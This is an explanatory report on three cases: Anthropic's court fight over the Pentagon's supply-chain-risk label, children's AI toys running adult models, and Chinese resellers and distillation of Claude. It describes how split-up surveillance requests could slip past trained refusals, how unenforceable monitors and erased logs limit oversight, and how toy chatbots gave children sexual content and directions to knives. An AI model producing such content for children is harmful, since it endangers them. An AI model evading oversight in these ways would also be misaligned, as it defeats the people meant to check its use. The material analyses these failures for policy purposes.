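| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Who might pose the risk, under that law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision on the label | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

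Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, secretly add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin concluded that this definition covers hidden attacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms doesn't meet it.

She also found that the government's account of the danger had changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and then argued that Anthropic might deliver a corrupted model in a future update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, so its case depended on whether it trusted Anthropic.

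Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It did not describe any milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. She struck down the label and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against contractors, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

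Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, also said that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through normal procurement. The Pentagon instead used the rarely invoked 2018 law, and the appeals court allowed it. The majority held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

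The 2018 law's wording probably helped the government, because it doesn't require the source of the risk to be an adversary. The judges also differed about what makes a supplier risky. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude are also unpredictable and opaque, so if unpredictability alone were enough, the Pentagon could exclude any AI lab.

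Katsas's concern about constrained models also confuses the clauses in a usage policy with a model's trained refusals. Of the two, only refusals can make the software stop working, which could be dangerous in the middle of an operation. Removing the two prohibitions from the contract would not have changed how the model behaved. EdgeRunner's test didn't cover Claude Gov, but the refusals it recorded from commercial Claude models show why an officer might worry.

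The Pentagon guards against such failures mainly by testing. The department and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into use, with prompts that resemble real tasks. This should reveal frequent refusals but could easily miss rare ones. If a model wrongly refused one in every thousand requests of a certain kind, a test with 500 such requests would have about a 61% chance of finding no refusals. The Pentagon would face the same difficulty with a model from OpenAI or Google.

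### What contractors may do now

The appeals court upheld the label, so contractors still can't use Claude in their work on Pentagon contracts. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described this effect in April, when the same court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. A contractor such as Palantir therefore needs a different model for its Pentagon products. Under Judge Lin's ruling, it may still use Claude for commercial customers and for other federal agencies that want it.

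The hardest cases are those in which a contractor uses Claude as a tool, for example to write code for a Pentagon system, without putting the model in the finished product. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court in the San Francisco case that the label didn't forbid this, but that the Pentagon could separately ask contractors not to do it. Those statements concerned the label that Judge Lin later struck down, so contractors can't be sure that they also apply to the one that survived.

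Some contractors may decide the distinction isn't worth the trouble. Attorneys at Blank Rome, writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If contractors stopped, Hegseth would get much of the effect of the order Judge Lin blocked. This would also be hard to challenge in court, because each company would be making its own business decision.

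The ruling could affect other suppliers that disagree with the Pentagon. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more reluctant to make disputes public. CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision has increased contractors' uncertainty. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its members do have to plan around the ruling.

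On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The case was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights litigation.

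In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a new hearing wouldn't guarantee that Anthropic wins.

### OpenAI's contract and the other suppliers

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract provides access to the model only through the cloud, which OpenAI presents as a safeguard against autonomous weapons. Nobody can install the model on a drone without a copy of it, so this protection depends less on an officer reading and obeying a usage policy.

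However, a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a communications link, unless the enemy cut the link. Keeping the model in the cloud also does very little to prevent mass surveillance, because agencies would search such enormous databases in a data centre anyway. Anthropic's contract prohibited mass surveillance outright, but Anthropic had no way of detecting it.

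A lab whose model runs in the cloud can't necessarily see how customers use it. That depends on who controls the servers and who may look at the records. Amazon's cloud hosted Claude on the classified networks, yet Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts. OpenAI would know much more than Anthropic did if its own staff could monitor the traffic, but not if only the Pentagon could.

OpenAI and the Pentagon had also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Judge Lin's order notes that Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that *The Information* published in March. Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so he was not neutral. A filter that OpenAI controls could block some prohibited requests even if nobody at OpenAI saw them. If the Pentagon could switch it off, the filter would offer little more protection than a promise not to make those requests.

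The eight companies, including OpenAI, that had agreed by May to supply the classified networks accepted the Pentagon's general approach of "lawful operational use". Under terms like these, the law is the main limit, and the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually decide what the law allows. Outsiders will have trouble challenging the lawyers' decisions about classified work because they won't know about most of them.

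The Pentagon could therefore replace Anthropic fairly easily. By refusing, Anthropic could keep Claude out of work it considered wrong, but it could not stop the Pentagon from doing that work with another model. If most of the leading labs had insisted on the same two prohibitions, the Pentagon would have had a harder choice between accepting them and using a weaker model.

### What Anthropic could see and enforce

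When an ordinary vendor breaks Anthropic's rules, Anthropic can examine the vendor's traffic and cancel its key. It could do neither on the Pentagon's classified networks. Judge Lin described the usage policy there as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

Claude Gov included a monitoring program that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't block anything. According to German, secure systems that connect commercial models to classified files often erase the questions and answers when a session ends. When they do, even a Pentagon inspector checking for breaches might find little to read.

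Anthropic also had no way to switch Claude off. A model on these networks stays as it is until the customer replaces it. If Anthropic had learned of a breach in January, it could have refused to supply the model due in the spring, but the old model would have kept working. Anthropic could have asked Palantir or Amazon to withdraw it, but they would have had to cut off their own customer. Anthropic would also have had to find out about the breach first. A supplier that can't inspect its customer's work may depend on leaks and journalists, as Microsoft did when reports emerged of how Israel's Unit 8200 was using its cloud.

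The lab's remaining technical control is the model's training. Anthropic could train Claude Gov to refuse requests that obviously involve mass surveillance, and the refusals would work even on a network that Anthropic never sees. But mass surveillance consists of many small tasks that each look harmless. Suppose 50 analysts each ask Claude to summarise the movements of 200 people a day. In a year of 250 working days, they would cover 2.5 million people. Each request might look like a legitimate question about a single foreign spy, particularly if the file didn't give the person's nationality. Someone would have to count the requests to notice the pattern, and on the Pentagon's network only the Pentagon and its contractors could do that.

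## AI toys: children's products built on models that bar children

A child's question to a talking teddy bear may well pass through OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can scan it, but the text may not show that a child asked it. This problem differs from the one Anthropic had with the Pentagon, when it couldn't read what the Pentagon asked Claude.

OpenAI, Meta and xAI don't let children under 13 use their chatbots, and Anthropic requires users to be 18. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that these limits don't seem to apply when another company puts the model in its own product. The toy maker holds the account, and the child never signs up. OpenAI supplies several makers of children's toys and has said it is their responsibility to "keep minors safe".

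So the labs turn away children but accept toy makers as customers. Toy makers need a model that refuses more than the original, the opposite of what Abliteration.ai sells. For example, a model should tell an adult where people usually keep knives, but not a four-year-old. Labs design their general models mainly for adults, so toy makers have to add the extra refusals themselves.

### What the labs ask a toy maker

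In March 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published a test of how AI labs screen the developers who pay to use their models. It signed up with five labs as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. The name suggested that the company planned to make AI toys. Four of the labs asked only for basic details, such as an email address and a credit card.

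| Lab | Rule for companies making children's products | What it asked PIRG | Did PIRG build a bear there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed, but the company must keep unsuitable content from minors | Basic details | Yes |
| Google | Forbidden | Basic details | Yes |
| Anthropic | Its age limit for users doesn't seem to apply | The intended use, and whether the product was for minors | Yes |
| Meta | Its age limit for users doesn't seem to apply | Basic details | No |
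| xAI | Its age limit for users doesn't seem to apply | Basic details | No |

The "bears" were chatbots that PIRG set up to act like a child's talking teddy, and each took less than 15 minutes to build. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three platforms. The test is good evidence about sign-up, but because the labs had very little time to notice the bears, it is weak evidence about whether a lab would later catch a real product.

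Anthropic's questions didn't stop PIRG from building an AI toy bear. They could still be useful if Anthropic applied stricter filters to accounts that serve children, or checked those accounts more often.

Google has the strictest rule of the five labs, yet PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use its Gemini models. NBC News reported a total of more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading labs' models. Gadget Review reported over 20 for ChatGPT alone.

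These figures count advertisements, and a seller may name a famous model to help sell a toy that uses something cheaper. In December 2025 OpenAI was still trying to establish whether Alilo, which makes a talking bunny, was using its API, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. When a lab can't find a toy maker among its customers, the toy maker may be falsely claiming to use the lab's model, or it may be buying access through a reseller or under another name. The lab could cut off a hidden account if it found one, but it can do little about a false claim except object to the advertisement.

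### FoloToy's teddy bear

The best-documented case is Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. In tests for U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *TOYLAND REPORT 2025*, published that November, the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and advice on where to find knives and pills. It also held long conversations about sexual fetishes, including roleplay between a teacher and a student.

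OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report appeared, saying, "We suspended this developer for violating our policies" (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and carried out an internal safety audit (The National, 2025). By mid-December its Kumma bear was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer gave lessons on matches or kinks. When PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

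The suspension appears to have worked, though it's hard to say how much of the credit belongs to OpenAI, because FoloToy was also facing terrible publicity and had no AI toys on sale. It's also unclear which model the improved bear uses. In March 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore considers several possible explanations: FoloToy was advertising a model it didn't have, it had opened a new account under a different name (which PIRG's test suggests would be easy), or it had switched to one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI declined to clarify.

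If FoloToy did switch to an open-weight model, Kumma became safer after OpenAI lost all technical control over it. The improvement would then be mostly due to FoloToy's own protections.

Alilo responded less well to a similar warning. In 2025, PIRG got sexually explicit answers from Alilo's toy bunny, and the company said it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review". A year later, PIRG got more such answers, including advice on choosing safe words and using padded cuffs. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot.

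### What toy makers add, and how well it works

A typical AI toy records the child, turns the speech into text and sends it to a model along with the toy maker's standing instructions. These might include using short words and avoiding violence. The toy maker can also add its own filters, and some toys have parental controls. The Miko 3, a small robot for children aged 5 to 10, lets parents turn the chatbot off.

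Standing instructions are by far the cheapest of these protections, but they may become less effective during a conversation. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and two of them, Alilo's bunny and a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs, gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' safeguards became less reliable as the conversation went on.

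One likely reason is that the model works from the whole conversation so far, and models tend to follow early instructions less faithfully as a conversation grows. Instructions of 300 words might make up three-quarters of the text after a minute of talk, but a twentieth after an hour. A toy maker that tested its product only with single questions would miss this problem. Children may talk to these toys for a long time. Some companies limit free use to 30 hours a month, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews media and technology for families.

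In January, Common Sense Media published its own tests of the Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem. All three had guardrails on sensitive topics, but 27% of their answers were unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. In one example from Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), a tester posing as a child asked the Miko 3 for a good place to jump from. The toy answered "Your roof or a window", with a reminder to be safe.

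A filter that searches for alarming words would have trouble with that question, which contains none. Bondu came closer to a sensible answer in another test. It said where unsafe objects in the home are but told the child to ask a grown-up before touching things like sharp kitchen tools. It did not treat the question as a possible sign of self-harm.

The 27% is a share of answers, and at least some of the questions were designed to draw out bad ones. A child who asks for dinosaur stories would presumably get far fewer bad answers. PIRG's 29% is a share of toys (two of seven), so its closeness to the 27% is a coincidence. Neither figure is the chance that a child will hear something harmful in a week of play. Estimating that would require a sample of children's real conversations, which parents might understandably not want to share.

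The Miko 3 has since improved, at least by PIRG's account. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that in PIRG's 2026 tests, the robot was less likely to protest when a researcher ended the conversation. Miko says that PIRG's report named the robot as having the most consistent guardrails, and that the robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety tests. Beating those models is a low bar, since labs don't design them for five-year-olds. Miko also cites a certificate of compliance with COPPA, the American children's privacy law, but that law governs what data companies collect from children, so a toy could comply and still give terrible advice.

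In November 2026, NBC News found a different kind of failure in the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat sold for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. The toy gave testers a definition of gang rape and a graphic account of the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*). Much of this would be unremarkable in an encyclopedia, and a lab that scans for harmful text has little reason to block an accurate description of a war crime unless it knows the listener is a young child.

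Privacy makes the lab's position more awkward. To catch another toy like Kumma, the lab has to examine what children say to their toys, so one more company handles those conversations. PIRG found that Curio's Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The Ropet also unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in the "Minor Mode" that Ropet says prevents this. In March 2026 a group of senators asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, to act on AI toys. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), cites PIRG's findings that some toys misrepresented their data practices and failed to get consent.

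Outsiders know little about how most toy makers test their own products. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to several chief executives asking what safeguards they use. More than 100 experts and organisations then urged the companies to publish their answers, according to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*. Fairplay is an advocacy group that opposes AI toys, but a company confident in its tests would have little to lose by publishing them.

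### Checking first or suspending later

OpenAI told PIRG that it acts against developers who break its rules and runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. But PIRG, a consumer group that tested a handful of toys, seems to have found the problem with Kumma first, since the suspension came a day after its report. OpenAI allows much sexual material for adults, so a classifier might have passed many of Kumma's conversations unless its input also included the fact that the customer made teddy bears.

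A lab could ask developers at sign-up whether they are making a product for children. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's study, told Futurism that an AI company should at least want a list of the developers who say they are. The lab could then turn on stricter filters for those accounts and test their products. This need not take much staff time. Suppose a lab signs up 100,000 developers a year, and 200 of them make children's products. If it asks everyone and reviews only those who answer yes, its staff will read one application in 500. Some toy makers would lie, but the lab could then suspend them for lying without proving that a child came to harm.

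Checking an applicant still wouldn't reveal how the toy behaves, because the toy usually doesn't exist at sign-up. Kumma's long sexual conversations became known only after someone talked to the finished bear. The lab would learn more by testing a toy shortly before it goes on sale, and again whenever the company changes the model or its instructions. The company can make these changes remotely, so a bear bought in October may behave quite differently by Christmas.

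The main advantage of suspension is that it is based on what a toy has done. It also gives other toy makers a reason to be careful. But it comes after children have had the toy, and it may leave their parents with a $99 bear that no longer talks. It is also a weak penalty if a banned company can return with a new email address and credit card. It probably works best on companies with a reputation to protect. By December 2025 Mattel, the maker of Barbie, had become less enthusiastic about its partnership with OpenAI, according to The National.

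Labs could sensibly use both methods, since each catches toys that the other misses. OpenAI already checks the identity of security workers before relaxing its safeguards for them, so it could ask a toy maker for more than a card number. OpenAI's November approval rule doesn't do this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) describes an exception for built-in models that would normally cover a talking teddy bear, though OpenAI's other rules still apply to the toy.

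### Retailers and states step in

Shops have recently done more than the labs to keep these toys from children. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show the toys are safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499.

By 2 December Amazon had removed most of the AI toys, according to a Fairplay statement quoted in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). Amazon says that brands selling AI toys must now get its approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. A retailer is well placed to run such a check because it can test the finished toy. But Amazon hasn't explained how it will decide which brands to approve, and its removals don't closely follow PIRG's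 results, since they included Miko's products as well as Alilo's and GoLabs'. Fairplay noted that Amazon had missed a few toys and that eBay hadn't taken similar action.

Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks children's AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. But its online store had offered the Contixo cat until NBC News asked about it. Walmart, Target and Macy's then agreed to remove the toy.

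Two states have gone further and passed laws to pause sales. In September California's governor signed a four-year moratorium, starting on 1 January 2027, on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16. New York followed on 24 November with a five-year moratorium, starting on 22 February, that covers toys for children aged 12 and under. Neither will affect sales this Christmas. Both restrict the making and sale of toys, so a lab could still sell access to its model to a toy maker that sells in other states.

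Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced California's bill, said the pause would give the state time to get the protections right. That is reasonable because there is no agreed test for whether an AI toy is safe. But a company that has fixed its toy may have to stop selling it, just like a company that hasn't, which weakens the incentive to fix anything before 2031.

Sellers may also try to avoid the bans by relabelling their toys. In many of the Amazon listings the coalition found, sellers promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age range of 16 to 18 elsewhere on the page. A seller might argue that the stated age range puts such a toy outside both laws, but that argument would be hard to defend for a plush bunny advertised to toddlers.

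## Resellers serving customers in China

Companies in China can't rent models directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, even for bookkeeping, while a US company needs little more than an email address and a credit card to rent most leading labs' models. Many Chinese customers therefore buy from resellers, who pass their requests to the American models without the labs' permission and often charge a small fraction of the official price.

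### Country and ownership rules

*Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of resold access by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists China, Russia and Iran among the places where customers can't reach OpenAI's API directly. It also describes regional limits on Google's Gemini models, and says that providers impose such limits for legal and security reasons. An OpenAI customer who signed up in a supported country may have trouble logging in while visiting an unsupported one, according to the company's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

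Anthropic added its rule on majority-owned companies in September 2025 because Chinese firms were still using Claude through subsidiaries Anthropic said were "incorporated in other countries". TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the rule the first public ban of its kind by a major American AI company and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions in revenue.

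A 50% threshold is only a rough measure of whether the Chinese authorities could pressure a company. A Chinese investor with 45% of the shares and most of the board seats might control a company that falls below the threshold. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes Anthropic as targeting ownership structures that "subject them to control" from places it doesn't serve, so Anthropic might exclude that company anyway.

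In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). The company can require this check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

### Who sells, who buys and what they pay

Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations". According to Qian, they advertise openly on the shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and Telegram, and public lists rank the larger services by price and reliability. Smaller sellers buy access wholesale and repackage it for individual customers. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges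 in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that the market is growing rapidly.

The market's size is uncertain. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives the number of servers as more than 10,800 in its summary, far below the 80,000 in its headline. Both figures count servers rather than businesses, and one reseller can run many servers.

Most sellers are hard to hold to account. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 services, 15 of them run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves. Only one had a valid company registration in China, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. The resellers break Chinese rules as well as the labs' terms, because China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian says the authorities usually leave small resellers alone, but that the risk rises as they grow.

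The buyers include programmers, students, professors, hobbyists and companies that build the models into their own products. Engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*). Zhang and colleagues examined papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 whose published code called a language model's API. Of these, 21 used a reseller. In a wider search, they found 187 papers that relied on at least one of the 17 services, most of them by authors in places such as China where the labs restrict access.

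Qian reports that resellers typically charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of official usage. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 resellers for the security company Vectoral. The cheapest sold at a median discount of 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

Resellers can charge so little partly because some of the access they sell costs them almost nothing. They resell other people's unused allowances and split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Resellers may also save money by supplying a cheaper model without telling customers, or earn more by selling their customers' conversations.

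### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

Zhang and colleagues tested the first of these suspicions between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers, which gave them 24 products to compare with the originals. Three of the models came from OpenAI, three from Google and two from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

The researchers tested each product by sending it questions chosen to distinguish between models, then comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 products matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. When the researchers tried the method on models they were running themselves, it wrongly flagged genuine models 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 genuine products would produce about one false alarm.

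The 45.83% includes apparent upgrades as well as downgrades. In four of the eleven mismatches, the answers resembled a newer or larger model than the buyer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The other seven look like downgrades. At one reseller, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. At two, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, an old, small model from Z.ai.

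The GPT-5 result is puzzling because those two products scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The resellers may have been using some other model or sending only part of the traffic to a weak one.

A product can also perform poorly even when it appears to be the right model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, whose products all passed the identity test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. A student asking for help with an essay might not notice the drop in quality, but a clinic that built a symptom checker on the product could harm someone.

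The researchers found no link between a product's price and its accuracy, although 24 products are too few to rule one out. They didn't test Claude, the model that dominates descriptions of the market, and they covered only three of the 17 resellers, so buyers of resold Claude might fare better or worse.

### What happens to the prompts

A reseller can keep everything that passes through its servers. For a programmer, that might include an employer's source code and passwords, along with Claude's worked solutions to real engineering problems, which are valuable to other labs as training data. In May 2026, some Chinese developers told Qian that resellers used cheap access to attract customers and made their real profit from these records. Qian could not verify that resellers were systematically selling the records.

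Stronger evidence came in September, when Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the Chinese company SenseTime had trained models on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The vendors had obtained the conversations from intermediaries that logged their users' chats. Anthropic also accuses the lab MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company that conceals the connection. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect training data.

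Resale also makes it harder for a lab to tell what its customers are doing. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of those customers used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A Chinese app studio used resold access to run fake dating profiles. Over two weeks in April, it used more than 4,700 of them to talk to at least 25,000 people.

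Anthropic can close a reseller's account, but the customers can move to another reseller. Most of these customers are probably doing nothing worse than breaking the regional rule. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, mostly ordinary civilian science.

### Accusations of copying

Anthropic's larger complaint is that Chinese labs use false accounts to copy its models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects when a competitor distils its models secretly, on a large scale and in breach of its terms.

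In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google made similar accusations against Chinese companies that month.

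Anthropic then wrote to US senators about Alibaba in June (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that operators linked to Alibaba had allegedly used more than 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report gave much higher totals. The daily averages below are based on those totals and assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

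| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

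These figures don't measure how much each lab learned from Claude. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and Z.ai used it to grade and clean data. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the copied answers to help train three generations of its Qwen models, but doesn't say how much this improved them.

Moonshot allegedly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. It says DeepSeek did the same with selected customers. Some Chinese companies that had chosen a domestic model were therefore unknowingly sending confidential documents to an American one. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about an individual in Chengdu.

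The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three labs named in February had responded by publication. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry said American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

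Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate, so Tian's point about common practice doesn't rebut the allegation. The dispute is over who controlled the accounts and what they did with the answers. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who ran the campaigns, but outsiders can't inspect the traffic, and Anthropic competes with every company it accuses.

Qian's more useful criticism is that Americans writing about the resale networks wrongly treat them as tools built for a few Chinese labs. Most of the market serves ordinary users. Anthropic's September report partly supports the criticism, since it found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the same accounts as Alibaba's. Closing a network that serves several companies will disrupt all of them, but sharing a network also makes it harder to tell which company sent which requests.

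### Lawful routes

A Chinese-owned company can lawfully use some American models from abroad. OpenAI's country list is based on location, so a subsidiary in a supported country may be able to buy from OpenAI even if Anthropic would refuse it. The subsidiary would still have to keep colleagues in China from using the service, because OpenAI also forbids customers to offer access there. A foreign joint venture in which a Chinese company owns half or less might also be able to use Claude, if it operates in a supported country.

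Cloud companies can provide another route if they sell a lab's models under their own terms. Microsoft's Azure service sells OpenAI's models, and Zhang and colleagues don't count this as unauthorised resale, because Azure is a publicly documented channel. Anthropic restricts this route more, since its regional rules also cover people who use Claude through a cloud provider.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that academics work with co-authors in supported countries, who would run the tests through official accounts. They also want labs to offer academic prices and sponsored access, within the limits of export law. These measures might help a university group that has one experiment to run, but not a programmer who wants to use Claude all day.

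The simplest lawful option is an open-weight model. A company in Shanghai can run a Chinese one on its own servers, with no reseller reading its prompts.

### Does the rule still deny much?

Chinese models are now good enough that many customers could do without Claude. AISI measured a gap of a few months in hacking ability, which suggests that a company using GLM-5.3 isn't far behind one using Claude. For a firm that writes accounting software, being a few months behind may be only a nuisance.

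Chinese programmers still go to some trouble to get Claude, and WIRED notes that outside tests continue to place the leading Chinese open models behind it. But resold Claude is so cheap that the demand is weaker evidence of a large gap in quality. A developer who buys $200 of usage at one yuan to the dollar pays about $28, and might choose differently at the full price.

Customers in China who get around Anthropic's ban through resellers often pay less than its legitimate customers, even though an imperfect ban usually makes the forbidden product more expensive. But the ban does deny them a dependable service, because they can't be sure which model they are using, who is reading their prompts or whether the seller will exist next month. A hobbyist may accept these risks, but a bank or a carmaker with trade secrets probably won't.

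Anthropic seems to have protected its strongest models more successfully. It says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to use Fable to improve its own model's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. Vetting customers and filtering requests may therefore protect a dangerous ability better than restricting access by country.

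The country rule has done less to prevent copying. All the campaigns in the table took place while Anthropic's ownership rule was in force. The rule could still have reduced copying, and some of the rise in reported exchanges since February may be due to better detection. But if Anthropic is right that its rivals gain a lot from these exchanges, resale is helping to shorten the lead that the rule is supposed to protect.

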